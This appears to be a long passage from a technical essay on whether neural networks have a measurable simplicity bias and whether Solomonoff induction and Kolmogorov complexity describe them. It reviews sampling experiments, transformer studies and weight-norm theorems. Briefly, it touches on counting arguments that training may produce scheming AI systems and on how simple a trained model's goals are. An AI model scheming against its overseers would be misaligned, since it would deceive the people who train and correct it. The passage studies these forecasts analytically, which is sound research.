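Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that such theorems do not support the razor, since a very similar theorem would support a preference for complex hypotheses. The formula, like the argument for small classes of functions, depends only on the number of rules, so a list of a million very long programs would have the same guarantee as a list of a million short ones.

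Zach Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis responded to Herrmann in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025). A defender could reply that the theorem helps only if some rule on the list fits the data. If short programs fit the data in many real problems, while arbitrary lists of long programs rarely contain one that does, then a learner restricted to short programs will benefit from the guarantee more often. But this reason to favour short programs depends on their fitting the data in many real problems, which the theorem does not establish.

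### What remains if the bias is named

Sterkenburg applies his criticism to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), by Chris Mingard and colleagues. They gave networks random weights and found that the probability of getting a given function falls roughly exponentially with a version of its Lempel-Ziv complexity, a computable measure of how well a string compresses. They also mentioned "an interesting qualitative similarity" between Solomonoff induction and learning in such networks, and suggested exploring the connection.

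Sterkenburg calls it interesting and possibly significant that the networks' prior resembles the distribution associated with a popular compression algorithm and generally matches real-world data. He adds that coding theory may help to analyse this further. But he says that treating this prior as a proxy for "the" universal simplicity prior "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". He thinks identifying this particular bias "can only be a starting point", and that researchers should go on to ask what kinds of data it is appropriate for.

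He acknowledges that Mingard and colleagues express their hopes for Solomonoff's theory cautiously. In a footnote he wonders whether these remarks are just "decorative prose", a phrase he takes from Keinath-Esmail and Louis. Louis also co-wrote the paper with Mingard.

Even if this criticism is correct, a forecaster can keep most of what they need. Suppose someone claims that, among networks with random weights, a function becomes a thousand times rarer for every ten extra bits in its compressed length, as measured by a named compressor. This claim is specific enough for experiments to refute, and it is no less informative without the reference to Solomonoff.

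Solomonoff's theory does not justify substituting one measure of simplicity for another. Measuring how well a function's outputs compress, for example, does not show that "get gold" is simpler than "get gold coins" inside a trained model. That comparison needs its own measure, along with evidence that training favors what is simpler by that measure.

### Networks of fixed size

The structural objection arose in the discussion of an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) attacks a common argument for expecting scheming. Evan Hubinger responded with a counting argument about strings of bits. Belrose replied that he was assuming that conclusions about Solomonoff induction, which cannot be physically implemented, would carry over to gradient descent, which works very differently.

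A later comment, apparently also by Belrose, makes the objection more specific. Deep learning searches through the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, not through programs or circuits of different lengths. The comment concludes that Solomonoff's prior does not apply to networks, and it rejects two related priors for the same reason, one favouring programs that run quickly and the other favouring circuits with few components.

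*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* raises a similar objection to the claim that training will favour search procedures with simple objectives because such procedures have compact descriptions. The post says this claim is much weaker if every candidate uses a fixed amount of computation and nothing strongly optimises for short descriptions. Whether training favours short descriptions is the point in dispute, and whether a fixed size prevents it from doing so is a mathematical question that we can answer separately.

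The description of networks is accurate. A standard network has the same number of weights before and after training, and for an input of a given size it performs the same number of operations whichever function it computes. Hubinger replied that the formalism is easy to adapt to algorithms of fixed size, and his opponent asked him to show how.

### The padding derivation

Lucius's count of 1,000-bit programs, in the argument for "cheap" Solomonoff induction, suggests how to do this, and the same method works for any length T. Suppose a machine reads a random string of T bits as a program. Assume programs are self-delimiting, which means the machine can tell from the bits it has read where the program ends, and that it ignores any bits after that point.

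The share of all strings that run a given program of c bits is then

2^(T−c) / 2^T = 2^(−c).

The length T cancels out, so a 100-bit program is 2^20 (about a million) times as common as a 120-bit one, whether T is 200 or 200 billion.

Suppose, for example, that a machine's only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, and that T is 3. Four of the eight possible strings begin with 0, so they run the first program. Two begin with 10 and run the second. The other two programs get one string each. The shortest program therefore runs half the time, even though every string has the same length and probability.

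To find the total probability of a function f, we add the shares of all the programs that compute it:

P_T(f) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p of at most T bits that compute f.

This is the universal prior without the programs longer than T. It still favours short programs exponentially, even though the candidate strings all have the same length and no rule penalises longer programs.

Hubinger gave an informal version of this argument in the discussion of the essay by Belrose and Pope. If you have the simplest program that produces a straight line, you can keep adding comments or other bits that do nothing, and each addition gives you another program that produces the same line.

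Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) shows that some of Solomonoff's guarantees also hold when programs are restricted to a fixed length. It considers a predictor that starts with equal weights on all programs of T bits and updates them on the data. If the shortest program for the data source fits within T bits, the predictor's expected total log loss exceeds the unavoidable loss by at most that program's length.

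He then limits the running time and memory as well. For any program p that can run within the limits, the bound becomes

expected loss of the predictor ≤ expected loss of p + length of the shortest program equivalent to p on the limited machine.

For example, if a 100-bit program that runs within the limits predicts the data well, the predictor's expected total loss is at most 100 bits greater than that program's. The preference for short programs therefore remains even when the running time is fixed.

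Limiting computation can change which functions count as simple. A short program can factor a number by trying every possible divisor, while a faster method may need a longer program. Suppose these programs have 100 and 120 bits, and only the longer one finishes in time. Losing the shorter program reduces the function's share of the prior from about 2^(−100) to about 2^(−120). Simplicity is now measured by the length of the shortest program that runs within the limits, which may rank functions differently from Kolmogorov complexity.

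### Where the preference comes from

A fixed size allows a preference for simple functions but does not produce one. For example, a machine could use its T bits as a table of answers to T yes-or-no questions. Each set of answers corresponds to exactly one string, so all sets are equally likely, and the machine has no bias towards functions with short programs. If T is 20, the function that always answers yes has a probability of about one in a million, and so does every irregular pattern of answers.

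The table and the self-delimiting programs use the same coin tosses, but their machines turn strings into functions differently. This helps with another disagreement in the same discussion, over whether the universal prior expresses indifference. Hubinger said that it does, because each new bit is equally likely to be a zero or a one, and the preference for short programs follows from that. His opponent replied that requiring programs to halt introduces a strong bias towards short ones. The tosses are indifferent between strings, but the way the machine reads the strings introduces the bias, so the prior can still favour some functions over others.

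For a neural network, the corresponding question is how the parameter-function map turns weights into functions. A network has no marker after which it ignores the remaining weights, so units that aren't needed to compute a function may still affect the output unless their weights happen to prevent it.

As a rough calculation, suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and function A needs 10 of them while function B needs 20. Suppose also that random weights set each needed unit correctly with probability 2^(−30) and make each unused unit harmless with probability 1/2. If we ignore the number of ways to choose the units, A has probability 2^(−1290) and B has probability 2^(−1580), so A is much more likely. But if making an unused unit harmless were as unlikely as setting a needed one correctly, A and B would be equally likely.

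The padding derivation answers the claim that a fixed size and running time make Solomonoff's prior inapplicable. It does not show that weights behave like padded programs, and Bushnaq himself doubts that they do so in arbitrary architectures. The derivation also describes a random draw, so it does not address Belrose's broader point that gradient descent works differently.

Hubinger calls it a reasonable first assumption, though he does not claim, that the bias of machine learning is purely a matter of simplicity. His reason is that networks generally do not overfit (learn the training examples in a way that fails on new ones). He also suggests choosing the universal prior that best matches machine learning. Sterkenburg's criticism applies again here, because with enough freedom to choose the universal machine, one can find a match for any computable learner. A match found after seeing the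 learner is therefore no evidence for the theory. To test the theory, one would have to fix the machine first and then predict some property of networks that was not used in choosing it.

Belrose thinks the relevant notion of simplicity comes from the distribution of a network's initial weights, which under weak assumptions favours low-frequency functions. These are functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

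## The view that networks have a simplicity bias of their own, which can be measured

Random weights are easy to sample, and since 2018 a group around the Oxford physicist Ard Louis has sampled them to find out which functions they produce. The group counts how often each function comes up and compares this frequency with a specified measure of the function's complexity. They conclude that common networks are exponentially biased towards simple functions, even before training. Their reasoning uses a bound from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, but their evidence consists mostly of counts, which do not depend on that theory.

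### A bound on how often a function appears

The bound applies to many procedures that turn random inputs into outputs, and the parameter-function map is one of these. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map*, write it in a form that for networks becomes

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) − b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f. K̃(f) is a computable estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, usually based on a compressor. The constants a > 0 and b depend on the map but not on f. Theory predicts that a is close to 1, and Hamzi and Dingle set b to 0 by default. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function of complexity 20 comes up at most about once in a million draws, and one of complexity 40 at most about once in a trillion.

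The bound follows from the earlier point that any probability distribution can serve as a code, in which f takes about −log₂ P(f) bits. Anyone who knows the map can work out this code, so a description of the map followed by the codeword for f is a program for f. Therefore

K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(map) + a constant.

Rearranging the inequality gives the bound, with a equal to 1 and the true complexity K in place of the estimate.

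*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) lists five conditions on the map. The map's description must be short compared with that of a typical output. The map must have many more inputs than outputs, since otherwise the outputs' probabilities could not differ much. It must also have many possible outputs and be nonlinear. Finally, it must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which have short programs but high complexity as measured by a compressor.

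A program for the parameter-function map only has to read a list of weights, load them into the network and run it on every possible input. The program's length grows with the logarithm of n, the number of binary inputs, whereas a typical yes-or-no function of those inputs takes 2^n bits to write down. The first condition therefore holds when n is large. But most of the group's experiments use seven inputs, for which a typical function takes only 128 bits, and a program that simulates a network is probably longer than that. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions With Low Entropy*, acknowledge that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough, and that the bound's success in small systems is not yet fully understood.

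The bound also does not imply that a map has any bias. The machine described earlier that reads its T bits as a table of answers has no bias, yet it satisfies the bound, because each function has probability 2^(−T) and none has a complexity much above T. As Mingard and colleagues point out, the theory shows that if networks are biased, they should be biased towards simplicity.

The bound on P(f) is also only an upper bound. It limits how common complex functions can be, but simple functions can also be rare. For example, a perceptron, which is a network with no layers between its inputs and its output, cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, so P(f) is zero for this function even though its program is very short. Valle Pérez and colleagues mention further results showing that the outputs of random sampling are typically close to the bound. But these results concern typical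 draws, so a particular function's short program does not show that random weights often produce it.

### Counting the functions of seven inputs

To measure P(f), Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. The hidden units were ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so listing the network's output for each one gives a string of 128 bits. There are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such strings, and the network can produce almost all of them. The largest experiment drew ten billion settings of the weights.

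If all functions were equally likely, the chance of getting any function twice in ten billion draws would be less than one in a billion billion. In fact, some functions came up very often. When the functions were in order of frequency, the one in position r had a probability close to

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r).

This formula has no adjustable constants, and it implies that the most common function has a probability of about 1%. If it holds down to the least common of the 2^128 functions, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. However, ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities below one in ten billion, so the counts cover only about eight of these orders, and the rest of the range is extrapolated.

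The complexity measure was a version of Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is computed by reading a string from one end to the other and starting a new "word" after each stretch that did not occur earlier. The score is the average number of words in a forward and a backward reading, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 7 for these strings of 128 bits. A constant string scores 7 by definition. The function that returns its last input gives the alternating string 0101..., which has three words and scores 21. Irregular strings of this length score well over 100.

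Every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The same pattern appeared when complexity was measured by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, or by how often the output changes when one or two inputs flip. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect. The results exclude functions that appeared only once in a hundred million draws, because a single appearance can greatly overstate how probable a function is.

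With larger inputs, hardly any function would appear twice, so counting doesn't work. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a result about infinitely wide random networks, whose outputs on any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution that one can calculate. This let them estimate the probability that random weights give a set of images particular labels. They drew 250 settings of the weights of a convolutional network (a type designed for images) and used each to label 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR10 collection. The more probable labellings were also simpler, as measured by how few images lie close to another input with a different label.

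The same method estimates P(S), the probability that random weights fit all m examples in a training set S. They used it to bound the error rate ε on new examples:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The error bound holds with probability 1 − δ if training selects among the fitting functions in proportion to P(f). With 10,000 images in two classes, the convolutional network's error was 2.3% on handwritten digits (the bound was 13.4%) and 32% on CIFAR10 (the bound was 48.5%).

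Working backwards from these bounds gives a probability of about 2^(−2,050) that random weights produce the correct labels for the digits, and about 2^(−9,550) for CIFAR10. A prior with no bias would give 2^(−10,000) in both cases. The network's prior therefore favours both sets of correct labels, but those for the digits far more.

### A bias that can be proved

Counting shows that there is a bias but doesn't explain it. In their 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues prove that there is a bias in a simple kind of perceptron, which multiplies each of its n binary inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Let t be the number of the 2^n possible input combinations for which it outputs 1. If each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, independently of the others and of the weights' sizes, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n).

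We can see why from a perceptron with two inputs and weights of size 3 and 1. If both weights are positive, three of the four input combinations give a positive sum. If only the larger weight is positive, two do. If only the smaller is positive, one does, and if both are negative, none does. The four choices of signs are equally likely, so t is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The general proof shows the same happens with any number of inputs.

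With seven inputs, each value of t has a probability of 1/128. Only the function that always outputs 0 has t = 0, so it gets the whole 1/128. Seven functions split the same probability at t = 1, and a great many split it at t = 64. An individual function that gives the same answer almost everywhere is therefore much more likely than one that divides its answers evenly. Mingard and colleagues call this a bias towards low entropy.

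Entropy in this sense is a crude measure of complexity. The alternating string has the highest possible entropy, yet a very short program prints it. But low entropy does imply a fairly short logical formula, because a function that outputs 1 in only a few cases can be written by listing those cases. Samples also showed a bias among functions with the same t. In some cases this bias was clearly towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity, but its strength depended on how the weights were distributed. Mingard and colleagues also prove that in very wide networks each additional ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards low entropy.

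### The balance between number and probability

Even if each simple function is far more likely than each complex one, a randomly drawn function may still usually be complex, because there are so many more complex functions. The number of strings of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, in line with the earlier count of short programs.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), therefore distinguish P(f) from P(K), the probability that random weights produce any function of complexity K. If each function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), then

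P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−K) = 1,

so every level of complexity has about the same total probability. For example, a particular function of complexity 20 is 2^80 times as likely as a particular function of complexity 100. But a random draw is about as likely to produce some function of complexity 100 as some function of complexity 20.

Complex functions as a class lose weight only once there are training data. Suppose the correct function has complexity 30 and the training set has m yes-or-no examples. About 2^K functions have complexity K, each with weight 2^(−K), and on average a fraction 2^(−m) of them fit the examples by luck. The lucky functions at each level of complexity therefore have a total weight of about 2^(−m), while the correct function has weight 2^(−30). After 50 examples, the correct function outweighs all the lucky functions at any one level by a factor of about a million. This calculation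 ignores functions that fit the data much more often because they differ from the correct one on only a few inputs.

With a weaker bias, learning takes more data. If each function's weight were 2^(−K/2), the lucky functions of complexity 128 would together weigh 2^(64−m), while the correct function would weigh 2^(−15). The two weights would then be equal after 79 examples instead of 30.

The distinction also matters for forecasts about trained networks. Predicting that training will produce a certain simple function, rather than one of the many complex functions that fit the same data, means comparing one function with a class of functions. The odds between two individual functions are not enough to make this comparison.

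The abstract of the 2025 paper says that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. The 2023 preprint by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, more cautiously called it "strong enough to counteract" this growth. The main evidence in both versions is that P(K) is nearly flat for a small network with seven inputs, when complexity is measured by Lempel-Ziv. This supports an approximate balance in that network, but it doesn't establish an exact one or show that the same balance holds in other networks.

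### Weakening the bias

To test whether this bias explains why networks generalise, Mingard and colleagues needed a network whose bias they could change. ReLU networks were unsuitable because the size of their initial weights hardly affects the bias. If a ReLU network has no thresholds, doubling all its weights scales the output but never changes its sign. The researchers therefore used tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

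When the weights of a deep tanh network are small, two slightly different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. Physicists call this the ordered regime. In the chaotic regime, the weights are large and most units are close to −1 or 1. A small difference in the input can then switch some units from one end to the other, so the difference grows from layer to layer.

In the limit of very large weights and many layers, even inputs that differ in a single bit give statistically independent outputs. Choosing the weights at random then amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the 128 possible inputs. Every function has the same probability, 2^(−128), so there is no bias toward simple functions.

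Mingard and colleagues tested networks with ten layers of 40 units, drawing the weights from normal distributions whose scale σ_w ranged from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, P(K), the probability of drawing a function of complexity K, was nearly flat. At σ_w = 8, they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that most draws were complex.

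They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set. For simple target functions, the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than the one with σ_w = 8. It typically found functions simpler than the target, while the other network typically found more complex ones. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

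They also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find, using

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m.

The formula multiplies two factors. The first, P(K), comes from sampling random weights. The second is the chance that a function with error rate ε(K) fits all m training examples, averaged over the five most accurate functions available at each level of complexity. Neither factor uses results from training, yet the formula reproduced the main features of the distribution of complexities in trained networks, for both values of σ_w and several targets and training set sizes.

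This is the group's best evidence that the prior matters after training, though it comes from a tiny network trained with a modified form of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. Whether SGD selects functions this way more generally is a separate question.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR10, larger initial weights and more layers also led to more errors. This is weaker evidence, because the initial weights affect training as well as the prior, and the calculation behind the prediction is infeasible for systems of this size.

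These results are about a specific network and a specific measure of complexity, so they do not depend on the universal prior that Sterkenburg criticises. Mingard and colleagues claim to explain only why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. They think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the one present before training. The bias also helps only when the target is simple, as the University of Oxford Department of Physics notes in a commentary on the paper; averaged over all Boolean functions, networks do no better than guessing.

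### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, which differ considerably from the networks in these experiments. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues sampled small transformers with random weights and compared them with LSTMs. Their main measure was sensitivity, the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0, a function that returns one of its 20 input bits has 0.05, and a typical random function has about 0.5. Parity over all 20 bits has the maximum sensitivity of 1.

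They sampled between 75 and 1,000 models for each configuration, mostly with 20-bit inputs. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers were heavily concentrated at very low sensitivities. The LSTMs were more sensitive, though still less so than random functions. With the smaller starting weights that engineers use in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

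A similar difference appeared after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels until the networks made no errors. The learned functions became more sensitive as training went on, but those of the transformers remained much less sensitive than those of the LSTMs. In another experiment, the correct label depended on only a few of the input bits, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. The transformers generalised almost perfectly, whereas the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and generalised poorly.

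A function with low sensitivity also has low Kolmogorov complexity, but Bhattamishra and colleagues note that the converse does not always hold. Parity, for example, has a very short program, but a bias towards low sensitivity makes it unlikely.

### Networks without the bias

The bias also depends on how a network is built. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined untrained networks that take two numbers as input. They ran each network on a grid of points to produce a greyscale picture of its function, then measured the picture's complexity in three ways: how well it compresses, how much it consists of high frequencies (rapid changes from point to point), and a measure similar to the second that uses polynomials instead of waves.

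Networks of ReLU units almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth and weight size. With tanh or sine units, greater depth and larger weights made the functions much more complex. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every type of unit. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, almost eliminated the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of transformers do, raised complexity. The number of units per layer did not affect complexity.

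Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between low and high frequencies. With random weights, it produces images that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it useless in practice because it has no such preference.

Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias is a property of particular components, not of neural networks in general. This is compatible with the work of Louis's group, because Teney and colleagues measure the complexity of a typical draw, which depends on how many functions there are at each level of complexity as well as on the probability of each function. The tanh network with σ_w = 8 typically produces complex functions, yet it still favours individual simple functions by a factor of 10^25. Whether it has a "simplicity bias" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to the complexity of a typical draw or to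 the probability of individual functions.

Teney and colleagues found that virtually all random ReLU networks compute functions of low complexity, while Louis's group found nearly equal total probability at every level of complexity. The inputs may explain the difference, since neighbouring points on Teney's fine grid are much more alike than two of the seven-bit inputs that Louis's group used. If so, the balance between the number of functions at each level of complexity and the probability of each function depends on the inputs as well as on the network.

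Some components of a transformer raise complexity and others lower it, so one has to measure the overall effect. Teney and colleagues report that transformers with random weights produce simple sequences and that changes to the architecture make them more or less complex.

They also found that the complexity of a network's functions before training correlates strongly with their complexity after training. For some tasks, a network with a bias towards higher complexity generalised better. One example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. It is complex by their measures because its output keeps jumping as the inputs increase, but a very short program can compute it. A network that favours smooth functions can therefore be poorly suited to a function that is simple in Kolmogorov's sense.

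## Whether the simplicity of a network is Kolmogorov complexity

Researchers who study the simplicity of networks measure how well a function's outputs compress, how smoothly they vary, how many gates a circuit for the function needs, how large a network's weights have to be, or what share of weight space produces the function. Solomonoff's theorems are about the length of programs, and none of these measures is a program length. Anyone who wants to apply the theorems to a network has to show that one of these measures stays close to Kolmogorov complexity.

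There are reasons to doubt that a network's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. K is uncomputable, and it depends on the choice of programming language, so it can't be a property of the network alone. It also ignores running time, so a program that takes a billion years to print its answer counts as no more complex than one of the same length that takes a second.

### The digits of π

Kolmogorov complexity (K) and Lempel-Ziv complexity can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same string, such as the first 2^20 (about a million) binary digits of π. A few lines of code in an ordinary language can print these digits, so K is at most a few thousand bits. But the digits contain no repetition that a compressor can exploit. An irregular string of n bits has roughly n/log₂n Lempel-Ziv words, which gives a score of about n on the scale that Louis's group uses, so the digits of π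 score about a million, as coin tosses would.

One can also treat the digits as a function that takes a 20-bit position and returns the digit there. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has no loops, so if the program repeats a step a million times, the circuit needs a million copies of the gates for that step. Writing out the whole calculation this way could take more gates than a table of all the answers, so unless someone finds a shortcut, the function is about as complex for a circuit as a random one. The weights a network needs for this function depend on whether the network can repeat steps. No experiment could draw enough random weights to measure the function's share of weight space.

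Such large disagreements are rare. Most strings have no short program, so K and Lempel-Ziv complexity differ mainly on the few strings whose structure the compressor misses. The experiments with seven inputs use strings of only 128 bits, which is shorter than a program for the digits of π in most languages, so they could hardly detect such a difference. A strong correlation between P(f) and Lempel-Ziv complexity in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about K.

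### Networks that cannot loop

A standard network with a fixed number of layers resembles a circuit more than a program. It performs each operation once per input, so a longer calculation needs more layers or units. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) describes how a learner that picks the smallest circuit that fits the data has much of the statistical power of one that picks the shortest program, but does worse on tasks that need a program whose running time is much greater than its length.

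In 2002, Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which takes running time into account. Its postulate, according to *The New AI*, is that the total probability of all strings that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. One simple way to satisfy this is to weight a program of L bits that runs for t steps by 2^(−L)/t. Doubling the running time then halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

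*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that a variant of this prior can predict data from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data). Unlike Solomonoff's prior, the variant is computable, though not in polynomial time.

The speed prior still penalizes running time less than a measure of circuit size would. Suppose a program for the digits of π has 3,000 bits and runs for 2^40 steps. The simple weighting adds 40 bits for running time, for a total of 3,040. A circuit that wrote out every step would need at least 2^40 gates, or about a trillion. A network of fixed depth is closer to the circuit, since every extra operation needs its own units and weights.

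Language models that write out intermediate steps are an exception, because they reuse the same weights for each symbol they write. Given unlimited space, such a transformer can run any program. Each pass is still like a circuit, but the model can carry out a long calculation over many passes without more weights. For example, a procedure that searches through every possible plan has a short program and a long running time. A single pass of a network may be unable to run it, while a network that can loop may require fairly few weights to do so. Whether the procedure counts as simple therefore depends on which of these systems the forecast is about.

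### A theorem for looped transformers

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that Kolmogorov complexity and the size of the weights are closely related for one kind of looping network. The network is a transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly and adds a blank position to its context at each step so that it never runs out of memory. Every weight is a multiple of some fixed δ, up to a fixed maximum. Without this limit to constant precision, a single weight could store unlimited information in its decimal places.

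Musat measures a network by its weight norm, ‖θ‖, raised to a power p of at least 1. This is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 it is the quantity that engineers keep small through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. The theorem concerns the smallest norm of any such network that computes f:

min ‖θ‖^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂K(f).

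Here ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. If every nonzero weight is δ or −δ, the left side is the number of nonzero weights.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has k nonzero weights. Units with no nonzero incoming weights do nothing, so one can delete them, which leaves matrices with at most about k rows and k columns. A description of the network then states how many nonzero weights are in each row, and gives the column and the value of each. A column number takes log₂k bits, and everything else takes only a constant number of bits per weight. Together with a fixed program that simulates transformers, this description is a program for f, so

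K(f) ≤ k·log₂k + O(k),

where O(k) stands for a term that grows no faster than k. This means that k can't be much smaller than K/log₂K.

The other half turns a program of n bits into a network, storing the program in the positions of the nonzero weights. A b × b matrix can hold k equal nonzero entries in "b² choose k" patterns, so the pattern stores at least k·log₂(b²/k) bits. Musat sets b to about n/(log₂n)², and for very large n each nonzero entry then carries nearly log₂n bits. A small part of the network, the reader, keeps one pointer to a row and another to a column, and reads one entry per pass. The network copies the program into its context, and a fixed set of weights that simulates a universal machine runs it. As n grows, the reader and the universal machine become negligible compared with the matrix.

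If K is 2^20, the limiting formula K/log₂K gives 2^20/20, or about 52,400 weights of size δ, each accounting for 20 bits. Ignoring the smaller terms, the first half of the proof requires 65,536 weights, because 65,536 × 16 = 2^20. Musat's formulas for the second half give a matrix with about 386,500 nonzero entries, more than seven times the limiting figure. The number of entries comes within 10% of K/log₂K only when the program is longer than 2^370 bits, which is more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A more economical construction might converge sooner, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

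### Why the theorem cannot rank two goals

Suppose function A has a complexity of 2^20 bits and function B has 20 bits more. If the bridge premise held exactly, A would be about a million times as likely as B. By Musat's formula, their smallest networks differ by less than one weight of size δ. A 1% deviation from the limit amounts to more than 500 such weights, so B could have the smaller norm. The theorem could not be sensitive to a difference of 20 bits, because it holds for every universal machine, and switching machines can change K by far more than that.

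The theorem also describes the best possible network rather than one that training finds. Musat uses it to show that weight decay can act as a form of compression. Suppose the shortest combined description of a function and the data, given that function, has 2^20 bits, and each weight of size δ adds about 20 bits to the training loss. The function with the lowest penalised loss then gives a combined description whose length, divided by the shortest length, tends to 1 as the task becomes more complex. This function may differ from the one that gives the shortest description. The result assumes a global minimum over networks of every size and a penalty matched to the task's difficulty. Musat doesn't analyse the path that training takes and lists this among the paper's main limitations.

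The bridge premise is about probabilities, so it matters whether random weights of this network follow the universal prior. Musat's partial results suggest they do not. When the weights are drawn independently and the network grows, there are two cases. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network produces output, because output requires a unit with both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero connection to the output, and the chance that such a unit exists tends to zero. Musat leaves open whether networks with large norms might still give a sensible distribution over programs.

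Nor does the norm itself make a usable prior. Suppose each function gets the weight β^(−N), where N is its least norm in units of δ and β is any fixed number above 1. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and each gets about

β^(−K/log₂K) = 2^(−K·log₂β/log₂K).

When K is larger than β, the exponent is smaller than K, so the number of functions grows faster than the weight of each shrinks, and the total is infinite for every β. The smallest norm can therefore track K/log₂K in the limit without giving simple functions the exponential advantage that the four-step argument needs.

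### Circuits and formulas

For networks that don't loop, similar theorems lead to other measures of complexity. Jacot relates the weights of networks with residual connections to the size of circuits. His measure R is roughly the sum of the sizes of all the weights, each multiplied by how strongly it affects the output. Pruning can reduce a network to about R²/ε² connections, however many it started with, while keeping the error below ε. A circuit of similar size can compute nearly the same function. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, the pruned network has on the order of 10,000 connections.

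The converse is looser, because translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates in the worst case. Minimizing R therefore guarantees only a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest one, which could mean a million gates for a function that needs 1,000. Jacot suspects that the gap is this wide only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. R also depends on smoothness. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs hardly any gates, but it violates the condition in Jacot's theorem that small changes in the input produce small changes in the output.

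Jacot hopes that training finds small circuits because of a result about functions that are hard to approximate. The result covers functions for which halving the permitted error multiplies the size of the smallest circuit by more than four. Halving the error of a random average takes only four times as many samples, so averaging adds relatively little to the circuit size of functions this hard. A mixture of several such functions is therefore not much more complex than the functions themselves. This makes the set of such functions convex up to a constant factor, and gradient descent is least likely to get stuck on convex problems. Jacot estimates that language models are far inside this regime. But he has not proved that gradient descent reaches even an approximately smallest circuit, and calls that a future goal.

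*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a much smaller system, a two-layer network whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. According to Musat's summary, the complexity of such a network is equivalent to the length of a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which joins groups of conditions with "or", as in "(x and not y) or (y and z)".

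This measure ranks some functions very differently from K. Parity has a short program, but in disjunctive normal form the parity of seven bits needs a group for each of the 64 inputs with an odd number of ones, and each group needs a condition on every bit, for a total of 448 conditions. No function of seven bits needs more groups. So minimising the norm favours short programs in Musat's looped transformer and short formulas in the two-layer network, because the two architectures can compute different functions with a small norm.

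### Training a network to be short

One could avoid the question of which complexity ordinary training penalises, and design a training objective that penalises something close to K. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, do this for transformers. Their objective is the number of bits needed to send someone a model h and then the correct labels Y for known inputs X, given that model:

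−log₂α(h) − log₂p(Y | X, h).

The prior α determines how many bits are needed to encode each setting of the weights. Shaw and colleagues prove that some choices of α are asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the transformer's time and memory increase, the minimum of this description-length objective comes within a constant of the smallest total achievable when K(f) bits are used to encode the model.

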